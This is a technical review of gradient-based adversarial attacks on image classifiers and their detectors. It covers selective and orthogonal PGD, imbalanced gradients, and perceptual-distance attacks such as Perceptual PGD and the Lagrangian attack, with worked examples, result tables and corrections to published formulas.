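A perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image can move in 3,072 independent directions, one per pixel value. Each active constraint removes at most one of them, so with one detector score and one perceptual distance at their limits, at least 3,070 remain. Each pixel value at its limit also counts as a separate constraint. If 2,000 values have reached their limits and cannot move outwards, only 1,072 directions remain before the attacker considers any other constraint.

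The number of remaining directions says little about the cost to the attacker. If a constraint gradient pointed in a random direction, the projection would remove on average 1/3,072 of the squared length of the attack gradient, or about 0.03%. Ten such constraints would remove about 0.3%. But a single constraint can remove everything if its gradient is exactly opposed to the attack gradient. The cost depends on the cosine of the angle between the two:

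| Cosine | Progress kept, same step size | Progress kept, same step length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| −0.1 | 99% | 99.5% |
| −0.5 | 75% | 87% |
| −0.9 | 19% | 44% |
| −0.99 | 2% | 14% |

The middle column shows the share when the attacker multiplies the shorter vector $d$ by the same step size as before, which is the squared sine. In the last column, the attacker stretches $d$ to the length of $a$, which raises the share to the sine itself. On curved constraints, stretching also increases the violation that the correction step must repair. At a cosine of −0.99, it makes the step about seven times longer, so the violation grows about fiftyfold.

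Bryniarski and colleagues report that the gradient for fooling a classifier and the gradient for evading its detector often point in nearly opposite directions.

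## Alternating between two goals: selective and orthogonal gradient steps

The attacker needs an image within the size budget that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong label $t$ and that the detector accepts. The detector gives each image a score $g$, which is higher for more suspicious images. When the gradients for the two models oppose each other, a step that helps the attacker against one model hurts against the other. Swapping the objective and the constraint simplifies an attack on a classifier alone, but it doesn't solve this problem because, as Bryniarski and colleagues point out, one of the two networks always remains as a nonlinear constraint.

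Attackers have usually minimised a weighted sum instead, $\mathcal L+\lambda g$, where $\mathcal L$ is the classifier's loss for the label $t$. Bryniarski and colleagues propose two attacks that need no weight. In both, the attacker chooses at each iteration which of the two models to attack.

### Perturbation waste

The weakness of the weighted sum is what Bryniarski and colleagues call perturbation waste. A perturbation that must satisfy $c_1\le0$ and $c_2\le0$ wastes its budget if one of these values is well below zero while the other is still positive. For example, the detector's score may be far below its threshold while the classifier still gives the correct label.

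A one-dimensional example shows how this happens. Let the perturbation $\delta$ lie between 0 and 1. The classifier errs from 0.5 upwards, and the detector accepts the image up to 0.7, so any value from 0.5 to 0.7 is a solution. Write the two conditions as $c_1=0.5-\delta$ and $c_2=2\delta-1.4$, and minimise $c_1+\lambda c_2$ starting from zero:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Final $\delta$ | Classifier condition $c_1$ | Detector condition $c_2$ |
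|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | −0.5, met | 0.6, broken |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5, broken | −1.4, met |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.5, broken | −1.4, met |

No weight leads to a solution, because the weighted sum of the two goals is a straight line. At a weight of exactly 0.5, the line is flat and the attack never moves. At any other weight, the minimum lies at one end of the range, which is not a solution, so a better optimiser would not help.

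Some weight may work when the functions are curved, but Bryniarski and colleagues add that in the worst case no single value works at both the start and the end of the search.

### The selective rule

The first attack, selective PGD, steps along one gradient at a time:

$$d=\begin{cases}\nabla\mathcal L & \text{if the current label is not } t,\\ \nabla g & \text{if the current label is } t.\end{cases}$$

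The attacker moves by $-\alpha d$ and projects the result back into the size budget, as in ordinary PGD. Switching between the two goals acts like a weight that jumps between zero and infinity.

In the one-dimensional example with $\alpha=0.1$, five classifier steps raise $\delta$ from 0 to 0.5, where both conditions hold. A detector step then moves $\delta$ back to 0.3, and two more classifier steps return it to 0.5. The search therefore oscillates around the classifier's decision boundary, and the last iterate may well have the correct label again. Keeping the image with the lowest detector score among those labeled $t$ is safer.

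The rule, as Bryniarski and colleagues write it, checks only the label. Once the image has the label $t$, the attack keeps lowering the detector's score even if the image would already pass the detector. The extra steps help when the defender's threshold is unknown, because one run can then serve for several thresholds.

### The orthogonal rule and its subscripts

If the gradients are nearly opposite, selective steps keep undoing each other. Orthogonal PGD uses the same switch but first removes from the chosen gradient its component along the other one:

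$$d=\begin{cases}\nabla\mathcal L-\operatorname{proj}_{\nabla g}\nabla\mathcal L & \text{if the current label is not } t,\\ \nabla g-\operatorname{proj}_{\nabla\mathcal L}\nabla g & \text{if the current label is } t.\end{cases}$$

Here $\operatorname{proj}_u v$ is the component of $v$ along $u$. Take the gradients from the previous section, $\nabla\mathcal L=(1,3)$ and $\nabla g=(1,-2)$, and suppose the attack takes one step of size $s$ on each model:

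| Rule | Classifier step | Detector step | Total change in $\mathcal L$ | Total change in $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | $-s(1,3)$ | $-s(1,-2)$ | $-5s$ | $0$ |
| Orthogonal | $-s(2,1)$ | $-s(1.5,-0.5)$ | $-5s$ | $-2.5s$ |

The selective pair of steps makes no progress against the detector. The orthogonal pair lowers both values, although each of its steps is shorter.

The preprint by Bryniarski and colleagues has the subscripts reversed, with $\nabla\mathcal L-\operatorname{proj}_{\nabla\mathcal L}\nabla g$ in the first line. On the usual reading of the notation, this subtracts a multiple of $\nabla\mathcal L$ from itself, which changes the gradient's length but keeps it on the same line. In the example it gives $(1.5,\,4.5)$, and a step against that vector raises the detector's score by $7.5s$, which is worse than the $5s$ from a plain classifier step. The text below the equation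 describes the result as orthogonal to $\nabla g$, which is true only of the form given here. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), a paper on training detectors against such attacks, repeats the reversed subscripts, so anyone implementing the attack from a formula should check that the result's inner product with the other gradient is zero.

### Four published detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tested the attacks on four detectors that no one had broken before. The honeypot defence plants patterns in the classifier during training to attract attacks, then flags images whose activations resemble those the patterns produce. Dense-layer analysis (DLA) trains a second network on the classifier's activations to tell clean images from adversarial ones. The sensitivity inconsistency detector (SID) compares the classifier's predictions with those of a counterpart that includes a wavelet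 transform, on the theory that shifting the decision boundary changes the labels of adversarial images more often than those of clean ones. The fourth detector comes from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. It examines statistics of the differences between neighbouring pixels, known as SPAM features.

They ran the first three on CIFAR-10 with the original authors' code, and the researchers behind the honeypot and DLA defences confirmed that the adversarial examples worked. For the fourth, on ImageNet, they used their own version, which replaces the original ensemble of classifiers with a small neural network. The attack takes its gradients from a smooth approximation of the rounding step. That case therefore tests whether SPAM features can reveal an attack, rather than the exact published defence.

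Every attack targeted a random wrong label, which is harder than causing just any error. The $\ell_\infty$ budgets were 0.01 and 0.031 (about 8/255). An attack succeeds if the image is classified as the target label and the detector accepts it at a threshold that flags 5% or 50% of clean images. At 50%, an attacked image has to look less suspicious to the detector than the median clean image. Few defenders could accept flagging half of all clean images, but this threshold shows how far the attack can push the detector's score.

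The figures are success rates (%).

| Detector | Budget | Orthogonal, 5% flagged | Selective, 5% flagged | Orthogonal, 50% flagged | Selective, 50% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 0.01 | 100 | 99.8 | 93.0 | 50.5 |
| Honeypot | 0.031 | 100 | 99.6 | 92.0 | 62.8 |
| DLA | 0.01 | 37.4 | 83.0 | 16.3 | 44.1 |
| DLA | 0.031 | 100 | 100 | 71.8 | 86.5 |
| SID | 0.01 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 76.6 | 49.1 |
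| SID | 0.031 | 100 | 100 | 98.4 | 88.6 |
| SPAM | 0.01 | 98.8 | not run | 54.0 | not run |
| SPAM | 0.031 | 100 | not run | 62.0 | not run |

These figures come from the paper's tables. The text sometimes gives higher ones, including a claimed rate of over 99.9% on the honeypot defence even at the 50% threshold. The SPAM detector handled only about one image per second, so it was tested against the orthogonal attack alone.

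At the smaller budget, the original evaluations reported attack success rates of 2% against the honeypot defence, at most 13% against DLA, at most 9% against SID and 3% against SPAM. Those evaluations were clearly too weak. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the update rule, because Bryniarski and colleagues did not run a well-tuned weighted sum on the same detectors. Part of the difference may come from more careful attacks.

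On the honeypot defence at the 50% threshold, the orthogonal attack did slightly worse with the larger budget (92%) than with the smaller one (93%). Every perturbation allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one, so the attack must have missed some solutions.

### Why orthogonal steps may lose on dense-layer analysis

At the 5% threshold, the two rules differ by at most two percentage points on the honeypot defence and SID. At the 50% threshold, the orthogonal rule does much better on both, leading by 42.5 points on the honeypot defence and 27.5 on SID at the smaller budget. One would expect this gap if selective steps on the classifier keep raising a detector score that the attack had already lowered.

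On DLA, the selective rule has a higher success rate than the orthogonal rule except where both reach 100%. With the smaller budget and the 5% threshold, it succeeds on 83% of images, compared with 37.4% for the orthogonal rule. Bryniarski and colleagues don't explain the difference, so what follows is conjecture.

The one-dimensional example suggests a mechanism. The two gradients there, $-1$ and $2$, point in opposite directions, so the orthogonal projection leaves a zero step and the attack stays at zero. The selective attack reaches a solution in five steps. It raises the detector's score on the way, but the score started well below the threshold. The orthogonal attack doesn't use this margin because it holds the detector's score constant, however low it is. If the gradients on DLA are more strongly opposed than on the other detectors, the orthogonal attack may run out of iterations before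 it reaches the target label.

A larger budget leaves more ways to avoid the conflict, which fits the tie at 0.031. The results at the 50% threshold fit less well. A stricter threshold leaves less room, so the orthogonal rule should catch up, yet it still trails by 28 points at the smaller budget. However, if it often fails to reach the target label at all, it would trail at any threshold.

DLA reads the classifier's activations, which might correlate the two gradients, but the honeypot detector also reads them. The orthogonal rule projects even when the gradients point in similar directions, which slows the attack for no benefit. The step size or the number of iterations may also have suited one rule better than the other. To separate these explanations, an evaluator could record the angle between the gradients at each step and count how many failed attacks ended with the wrong label rather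 than a detection.

This angle has been measured for a newer detector, which Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Few Large Shifts*. It looks for inconsistencies between the layers of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, and one of its two scores measures how well small auxiliary networks can reconstruct earlier layers from the last one. On 1,000 adversarial examples made with PGD, the gradient for causing an error and the gradient for lowering this score had a median cosine of −0.762, and the cosine was negative for 99.8% of the images. At the median, an orthogonal step keeps about 42% of the progress on the classifier for the same step size, which is a substantial loss but would not stop an attack with enough iterations.

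An evaluator can run both rules instead of choosing one, and count an image as broken if either succeeds. On DLA with the smaller budget, this would raise the measured success rate from 37.4% to at least 83%. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their attack blindly, because it is not the only way to avoid perturbation waste and may be the wrong way for future defences. The attacker still has to adapt it to each defence.

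### Imbalanced gradients

Gradients can differ in length as well as in direction. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for a single classifier, with the margin loss written as $z_{\max}-z_y$, where $z_y$ is the true class's score. If the gradient of one term is much larger than that of the other, it determines the direction of the attack, which may be poor.

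In their illustration, the input is a single number at 0 that the attack can change by up to 2 in either direction. The gradient of $-z_y$ is larger and points towards $+2$, where the classifier is still right. The gradient of $z_{\max}$ is smaller and points towards $-2$, where the classifier is wrong. An attack on the full margin loss therefore moves towards $+2$ and fails, while an attack on $z_{\max}$ alone succeeds.

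Ma and colleagues measure the imbalance on real images using the pixel values at which the two gradients have opposite signs. They divide these values into two groups according to which gradient is larger in magnitude, add up the absolute entries of the combined gradient in each group, and report the larger total divided by the smaller. For example, if the gradients are $(1,-2,3)$ for $z_{\max}$ and $(-4,5,-1)$ for $-z_y$, their sum is $(-3,3,2)$. The gradient of $-z_y$ is larger in the first two entries, which gives a total of 6, and the gradient of $z_{\max}$ is larger in the third, which gives a total of 2, so the ratio is 3.

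On four defended CIFAR-10 models with high ratios, 20 steps of PGD on $z_{\max}$ alone fooled the classifier more often than 20 steps on the full margin loss. On a model with ordinary adversarial training and a low ratio, the full loss worked better. The margin decomposition attack by Ma and colleagues therefore first targets a single term, switching between the terms from one restart to the next, and then targets the full margin loss from the point it has reached. For six of 17 defences, it reduced measured robustness by more than 2% compared with the best existing single attack. Ma and colleagues name label smoothing, which trains a model towards less extreme probabilities, as a major cause of the imbalance.

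Bryniarski and colleagues describe their selective rule as following this decomposition, but margin decomposition switches terms on a fixed schedule, while the selective rule chooses the term based on the current label. The selective rule removes only part of the problem. Each classifier step now follows the classifier's gradient alone, but if the detector's gradient is 100 times as long and points the opposite way, one detector step with the same step size undoes 100 classifier steps. Scaling every step to the same length prevents this.

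Some defenders have treated opposing gradients as a protection. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector called BEYOND, which compares an image with 50 altered copies of itself, checking whether the copies get the same label and whether their internal representations stay close. He and colleagues argue that the attacker needs a large perturbation to pass the label check and a small one to pass the representation check, so the two gradients cancel out.

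Gradients can cancel only if the attacker adds them together. An attacker who steps on one condition at a time avoids this, though the conditions may still be hard to satisfy together. Yun and colleagues report that, under orthogonal PGD at the 5% threshold, BEYOND withstood 88.38% of attacks at a budget of 0.01 but only 13.80% at 8/255, the budget that CIFAR-10 evaluations usually use. Any conflict between its two checks did not protect most images at the larger budget.

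### Comparisons with weighted sums

Later comparisons don't consistently favour either approach. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) attacked its own CIFAR-10 detector with two versions of PGD. One used the classifier's loss in odd-numbered steps and the detector's loss in even-numbered steps, regardless of the current label. The other used a weighted sum of the two losses.

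| Attack | Classifier fooled (%) | Detection accuracy (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating, 0 epochs | 67.73 | 50.67 | 0.901 |
| Alternating, 1 to 5 epochs | 58.67–62.10 | 91.45–95.74 | 0.980–0.992 |
| Weighted sum, detector weight 0.2 | 68.25 | 98.94 | 0.9998 |
| Weighted sum, detector weight 0.8 | 48.01 | 98.15 | 0.999 |
| Detector loss only | 7.69 | 93.04 | 0.981 |

The AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. If zero epochs means the detector had not yet been retrained against the attack, the relevant comparison is between the first and third rows. Both attacks fooled the classifier on about 68% of images, but the alternating attack reduced detection accuracy to about chance, while the weighted sum hardly affected it. With an AUC of 0.901, the detector still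 usually scored adversarial images as more suspicious than clean ones, so a different threshold would have caught many of the attacks.

Yun and colleagues found the opposite on their layer-based detector. They report system robustness, the share of correctly classified images on which the attack fails to cause an undetected error. The figures (%) are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, and lower values mean a stronger attack.

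| Attack | 5% of clean images flagged | 50% of clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal PGD | 33.70 | 80.77 |
| Weighted sum, $\lambda=1$ | 20.72 | 68.53 |
| Weighted sum, $\lambda=0.5$ | 22.64 | 73.00 |
| Weighted sum, $\lambda=0.25$ | 23.39 | 74.83 |

All three weighted sums beat the orthogonal attack, by 10 to 13 points at the 5% threshold. The standard deviation over five runs was 8 points for $\lambda=1$ but under 2 for $\lambda=0.25$, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The attacks may have differed in more than their update rule, though. Yun and colleagues describe only the weighted sum as acting end to end on the detector's final score, with substitute gradients for the parts without useful gradients. They also did not report selective steps, which might have closed the gap as they did on DLA.

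Leaving out the selective attack also distorts their comparison with older detectors. They list DLA's robustness as 62.6% at the smaller budget and the 5% threshold, which is exactly what remains after the orthogonal attack's 37.4% success rate. The selective attack leaves only 17%, so DLA no longer looks like a moderately strong defence. The paper that introduced both rules had already reported this lower value.

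Joint objectives remain common in 2026. *USAD* (2026) proposes a statistical detector and tests it with PGD on the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic. This objective has no adjustable weight, so the balance between the two terms depends on their scales. *GraphRectify* (2026), a method for transferring detectors between networks, uses four attacks with up to 100 iterations, all of which optimise the same joint objective. Using several optimisers helps when one of them gets stuck, but not when the minimum of the objective violates one of the conditions.

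The choice of measure can hide perturbation waste as well. *Learning to Verify* (2026) reports the share of 1,000 adversarial examples that its detector accepts, but all of these examples have already reached their target label. The sample therefore excludes any attack that lowered the detector's score further than necessary and never changed the label. If 60% of attacks reach the target label and the detector accepts half of those, the bypass rate is 50%, but only 30% of all attacks succeed. Bryniarski and colleagues' measure counts every attempt, so it falls both when attacks miss the target label and when the detector rejects them.

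## Keeping a perceptual distance small while raising the loss

A detector gives the attacker a second network to fool. A limit on perceptual distance often does too, because the measures that agree best with human judgement are neural networks. The original image has a perceptual distance of zero from itself, so the attack starts within the limit and must then raise the loss as much as it can without exceeding it.

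### Measuring the distance with LPIPS

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, built two attacks for a limit on LPIPS. They pass an image through a network, take the activations of several layers, scale the activation vector at each position to length one, and divide each layer by the square root of its area. Joining the results gives one long vector $\phi(x)$, and the distance between two images is

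$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2 .$$

This version omits the learned weights of the original LPIPS, so its limits may not be on the same scale as LPIPS values in other papers. The attacker maximises the margin loss subject to $d(x,x+\delta)\le\varepsilon$.

The network that measures the distance can be the attacked classifier or a separate one. If it is the classifier, the attack can change the output only by changing activations, and those changes count towards the distance. A distance measured with a separate network may leave out some of them. Using a separate network also gives every tested model the same limit, which is why Laidlaw and colleagues use AlexNet, an early image classifier, for their evaluations.

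### Perceptual PGD

Each iteration of ordinary PGD takes the step of a given length that most increases the loss, to first order, and then projects the result back onto the feasible set. Neither operation has a simple formula when distance is measured with LPIPS, so Perceptual PGD approximates both.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss and $J$ the matrix of derivatives of $\phi$ at the current image, so that a small step $u$ changes $\phi$ by about $Ju$. The best step of perceptual length $\eta$ solves

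$$\max_u\;\langle g,u\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|Ju\|_2\le\eta .$$

At the solution, $g$ is a multiple of $J^{\mathsf T}Ju$, which gives

$$u=\eta\,\frac{(J^{\mathsf T}J)^{-1}g}{\|J(J^{\mathsf T}J)^{-1}g\|_2}.$$

Suppose an image has two pixels, the gradient is $g=(4,1)$, and $J$ is diagonal with entries 2 and 0.5. The distance is then four times as sensitive to the first pixel as to the second. For $\eta=0.1$, the formula gives the step $(0.035,\,0.141)$, with a predicted gain in loss of 0.283. A step along the plain gradient with the same perceptual length is $(0.050,\,0.012)$, with a predicted gain of 0.212. Perceptual PGD moves the second pixel further because changes there are harder to see, according to the metric.

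The inverse can also make the step too large. If the second entry of $J$ were 0.01, the formula would change the second pixel by about 10, although its whole range is 1, and the linear approximation is useless for a change that large.

For a real image, $J^{\mathsf T}J$ is too large to invert. Laidlaw and colleagues instead solve $J^{\mathsf T}Ju=g$ approximately with five iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which only requires multiplying the matrix by vectors. To compute $J^{\mathsf T}Jv$, they estimate $Jv$ from the change in $\phi$ after a tiny step along $v$, then multiply the result by $J^{\mathsf T}$ using backpropagation. Stopping after so few iterations probably also limits the exaggeration, because the method usually resolves the sensitive directions first.

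Hua, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Human Imperceptible Attacks and Applications to Improve Fairness*, derive a similar step for SSIM by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of $1-\text{SSIM}$. For the squared LPIPS distance, that matrix at the original image is $2J^{\mathsf T}J$, so the direction has the same form. They compute the SSIM matrix explicitly, which works for a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, but for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels the matrix would have about 72 billion entries.

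### Returning to the limit

After each step, Perceptual PGD checks the distance and, if it exceeds $\varepsilon$, moves the image back. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two ways of doing this:

- **Newton's method:** the attack repeats the correction step described earlier, aiming for a distance 0.01 below the limit. It usually needs two or three corrections.
- **Bisection:** the attack shrinks the whole perturbation towards zero and finds the scale at which the distance equals the limit. Ten halvings are enough.

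Neither method is guaranteed to find the nearest feasible point, but the choice between them affects the strength of the attack. The table gives the accuracy (%) of one ImageNet-100 classifier trained to resist perceptual attacks. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The Lagrangian attack, described below, projects only once, at the end.

| Attack | Network that measures LPIPS | Bisection | Newton |
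|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual PGD | the classifier | 43.3 | 49.7 |
| Perceptual PGD | AlexNet | 45.2 | 28.7 |
| Lagrangian attack | the classifier | 39.6 | 53.8 |
| Lagrangian attack | AlexNet | 4.2 | 2.4 |

Newton's method is better with AlexNet and worse with the classifier's own activations. When the distance uses the classifier's own activations, its gradient passes through the same layers as the gradient of the loss, so a correction that lowers the distance may also undo more of the attack. The appendix describes each method, in different places, as the one used throughout the paper, but the main results are much closer to the Newton figures.

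### The Lagrangian perceptual attack

The second attack replaces the limit with a penalty and maximises

$$L(x+\delta,y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(x,x+\delta)-\varepsilon\big).$$

Inside the limit the penalty is zero, and the attack follows the loss gradient alone. It proceeds as follows:

1. **Start:** it adds slight random noise to the image and sets $\lambda=0.01$.
2. **Direction:** it computes the gradient of the penalised loss and scales it to an $\ell_2$ length of 1.
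3. **Step length:** it makes a trial move of 0.1 in that direction and measures the change in LPIPS. If the change is 0.02, a step of 0.05 in LPIPS needs an $\ell_2$ length of 0.25. The intended LPIPS step falls from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/10$ during a run.
4. **Weight:** if the result of a run exceeds the limit, it multiplies $\lambda$ by ten. It makes five runs in all.
5. **Projection:** if the final image is still outside, it moves the image back to the limit.

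The final projection brings the image within the distance limit, as evaluation requires, but it can also cause the model to classify the image correctly again. A faster version for training skips the projection and raises $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 within a single run. Laidlaw and colleagues rule out this version for evaluation because its images may exceed the limit, as many did in later tests by Liang and colleagues.

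With a separate network for the distance, the approximate cost per image is:

| Attack | Steps | Forward passes per step | Backward passes per step | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 200 | 1 | 1 | 400 |
| Perceptual PGD, three Newton corrections | 40 | 13 | 10 | 920 |
| Lagrangian attack | 5 × 40 | 3 | 2 | 1,000 |

Each step of Perceptual PGD takes far more computation than a step of the Lagrangian attack, mainly because of the conjugate gradient iterations. The total computation is similar because the Lagrangian attack searches over penalty weights.

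### How strong the two attacks were in 2020, and since

Laidlaw and colleagues compared both attacks with AutoAttack on models trained in different ways. The figures are accuracies (%), with an LPIPS limit of 0.5. For CIFAR-10, the $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255 and the $\ell_2$ budget is 1. For ImageNet-100, they are 4/255 and 4.7.

| Data set and training | AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ | AutoAttack, $\ell_2$ | Perceptual PGD | Lagrangian attack |
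|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 49.0 | 19.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 39.5 | 47.8 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, perceptual | 28.7 | 33.3 | 26.6 | 9.8 |
| ImageNet-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 55.7 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-100, $\ell_2$ | 46.1 | 41.0 | 22.0 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-100, perceptual | 45.0 | 37.7 | 29.2 | 2.4 |

The columns do not all have the same feasible set, so a low figure on the right may reflect a loose limit as much as a good search. The last two columns share a limit, however, and the Lagrangian attack is much stronger than Perceptual PGD under it. Perceptual PGD therefore missed many adversarial examples that its constraint allowed.

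The Lagrangian attack has since lost its lead to PyGRANSO, which narrowly beat it in the LPIPS test described earlier.

Hua and colleagues tested their own attack and an older one, PerC-AL, on 1,000 ImageNet-style images and an undefended classifier. Their attack takes gradient steps on the cross-entropy minus PieAPP, a distance computed by a network trained on people's preferences between pairs of images. It stops when a wrong class's score exceeds the true class's score by a chosen margin. PerC-AL alternates between fooling the model and reducing a perceptual distance. DISTS is another learned metric. The two perceptual columns show distances multiplied by 1,000.

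| Attack | Success (%) | $\ell_2$ norm | LPIPS | DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_2$ steps | 100 | 1.56 | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| PerC-AL | 100 | 2.22 | 34.0 | 33.8 |
| Perceptual PGD | 95.75 | 6.60 | 81.6 | 51.1 |
| Lagrangian attack | 99.78 | 5.31 | 51.6 | 35.9 |
| PieAPP attack, margin 0 | 100 | 1.91 | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| PieAPP attack, margin 5 | 100 | 8.53 | 44.9 | 40.1 |

Plain PGD had a far smaller LPIPS distance than the two attacks designed around LPIPS, probably mainly because it stopped at its first success here. Both LPIPS attacks, as published, keep raising the loss until their steps run out. Requiring a margin of 5 made the PieAPP attack's LPIPS distance six times as large, while with a margin of 0 its distance was only about 7% smaller than PGD's. Stopping early therefore seems to have reduced the distance much more than choosing a perceptual metric did.

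### What human viewers noticed

Hua and colleagues considered human judges too expensive and relied on metrics, though they report visible grain in images from the Lagrangian attack and noisy patches in those from Perceptual PGD. Laidlaw and colleagues tested perception with online workers. Each worker saw an original ImageNet-100 image and its attacked version in random order, for one second each with a quarter-second blank between them, then said whether the two were the same. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. As a baseline, workers called 4.1% of identical pairs different.

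The success rates below come from models trained against the attack in question.

| Attack | Limit | Called different (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 4/255 | 11 | 44.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | 39 | 55.7 |
| $\ell_2$ | 4.7 | 12 | 59.0 |
| $\ell_2$ | 9.4 | 51 | 88.5 |
| Perceptual PGD | LPIPS 0.5 | 9 | 68.6 |
| Perceptual PGD | LPIPS 1 | 25 | 91.8 |
| Lagrangian attack | LPIPS 0.25 | 14 | 76.5 |
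| Lagrangian attack | LPIPS 0.5 | 27 | 98.4 |

At the same visibility, the perceptual attacks succeed more often than the norm-bounded ones. At an LPIPS limit of 0.5, the Lagrangian attack's success rate is 30 points higher than Perceptual PGD's, but viewers noticed its changes three times as often. When viewers noticed changes in 14% of its images, the Lagrangian attack succeeded on 76.5%, and interpolating between the two rows for Perceptual PGD gives about 76% at that visibility. Much of the Lagrangian attack's lead therefore came from changes that were more visible but equally small in LPIPS distance.

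Laidlaw and colleagues describe the Lagrangian attack at this limit as imperceptible, which is hard to reconcile with 27% of pairs being called different, against a baseline of 4.1%. Their claim that LPIPS tracks visibility better than norms do has stronger support. Across the attacks and limits, the mean AlexNet distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs called different, and even an untrained network did better than the $\ell_2$ norm. This correlation is between averages, so an individual image within the limit may still look altered.

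### Projecting one gradient or both

Some attacks minimise a visual loss alongside the attack loss instead of setting a limit on appearance. Let $a$ be the gradient of the attack loss and $b$ the gradient of the visual loss. Lowering the visual loss moves the image back towards the original, so the two gradients usually conflict. When they do, the attacker can use the projection from PCGrad, but has to choose which gradient to project.

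Suppose $a=(4,0)$ and $b=(-2,2)$. Projecting $a$ against $b$ gives $(2,2)$, and projecting $b$ against $a$ gives $(0,2)$. The attacker adds the two vectors and takes a step of size $s$ against the sum:

| Rule | Direction | Change in attack loss | Change in visual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | $(2,2)$ | $-8s$ | $0$ |
| Project the attack gradient only | $(0,4)$ | $0$ | $-8s$ |
| Project the visual gradient only | $(4,2)$ | $-16s$ | $+4s$ |
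| Project both | $(2,4)$ | $-8s$ | $-4s$ |

Projecting one goal's gradient keeps it from harming the other goal. When only the attack gradient is projected (second row), the attack no longer harms the image's appearance, but the full visual gradient cancels all progress on the attack. When only the visual gradient is projected (third row), the attack advances, but its full gradient harms the appearance. Projecting both gradients improves both losses in this example, although the attack advances only half as fast as in the third row.

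NPGA, an attack on classifiers that Zhu, Ren and colleagues published in 2024, projects the attack gradient towards less visible changes at each iteration, according to Li and colleagues. This preserves appearance but weakens the attack.

One-way projection can also limit how much the perturbation grows. If the visual loss is the squared $\ell_2$ distance, its gradient points along $\delta$, and projecting the attack gradient removes any component that would lengthen $\delta$. When the attack follows only the projected gradient, its steps are at right angles to the perturbation, like the uncorrected tangent steps on the circle earlier. Twenty steps of length $s$ then produce a perturbation of length only about $4.5s$, compared with $20s$ in a straight line. The step size and number of steps therefore limit the perturbation even if the attacker sets no explicit limit. An attacker with an explicit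 limit can avoid this by projecting only when the distance is close to that limit.

### GRASP

GRASP (Li and colleagues, 2025) projects both gradients and uses the technique for protection. The owner of a face photograph adds a perturbation that spoils the output of a model used to edit the face. The attack loss is the mean squared difference between the model's output on the original photograph and its output on the perturbed one. One visual loss is based on SSIM. The other uses a wavelet transform to extract the coarse, low-frequency content of both images, because people notice changes there most easily, and sums the absolute differences.

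Li and colleagues divide each of the three gradients by its $\ell_1$ norm and combine them in pairs:

$$G(a,b)=\begin{cases}\lambda\,a_{\perp b}+\mu\,b_{\perp a} & \text{if }\langle a,b\rangle\le0,\\ \lambda\,a+\mu\,b & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $a_{\perp b}$ is $a$ without its component along $b$, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are fixed weights. The update is a weighted sum over the three pairs, followed by a clip to an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, for 20 iterations.

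The printed signs are inconsistent. The vectors are gradients of a total loss to be minimised, but the update adds them. The loss also includes SSIM directly, and minimising SSIM would make the images less alike. An implementation should subtract the vectors and replace SSIM with $1-\text{SSIM}$.

The tests used 100 images from each of three face data sets. A defence counts as successful if the editing model's output changes by more than 0.05. The table shows results on the CelebA data set, alongside those of White-blur, an older method that uses only the attack loss. PSNR expresses the mean squared pixel error on a logarithmic scale, and a rise of 10 dB means the error is one tenth as large.

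| Editing model | GRASP success (%) | GRASP PSNR (dB) | GRASP SSIM | White-blur success (%) | White-blur PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 100 | 39.8 | 0.986 | 100 | 34.2 |
| AttGAN | 76.2 | 38.2 | 0.978 | 74.0 | 33.6 |
| HiSD | 100 | 41.5 | 0.990 | 100 | 35.5 |
| SimSwap (face swapping) | 96 | 39.6 | 0.988 | 90 | 35.0 |

GRASP matches or exceeds White-blur's protection with much less pixel error, but the abstract's claim of 100% success against attribute editing does not hold for AttGAN. GRASP's perturbations can also be easier to remove. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours in a 5 by 5 window reduced GRASP's success to 26.0% and White-blur's to 57.4%. Li and colleagues attribute White-blur's advantage to its low-frequency perturbations, which survive such averaging better. GRASP suppresses low-frequency changes to stay invisible.

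### What the ablation shows about projection

Li and colleagues also added the parts of GRASP one at a time:

| Losses | Success (%) | Change in model output | PSNR (dB) | Low-frequency distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack loss only | 100 | 0.504 | 34.2 | 119.4 |
| Plus SSIM | 100 | 0.455 | 35.8 | 88.7 |
| Plus low-frequency loss | 24.8 | 0.040 | 44.2 | 5.3 |
| Plus gradient projection | 100 | 0.465 | 39.8 | 42.5 |

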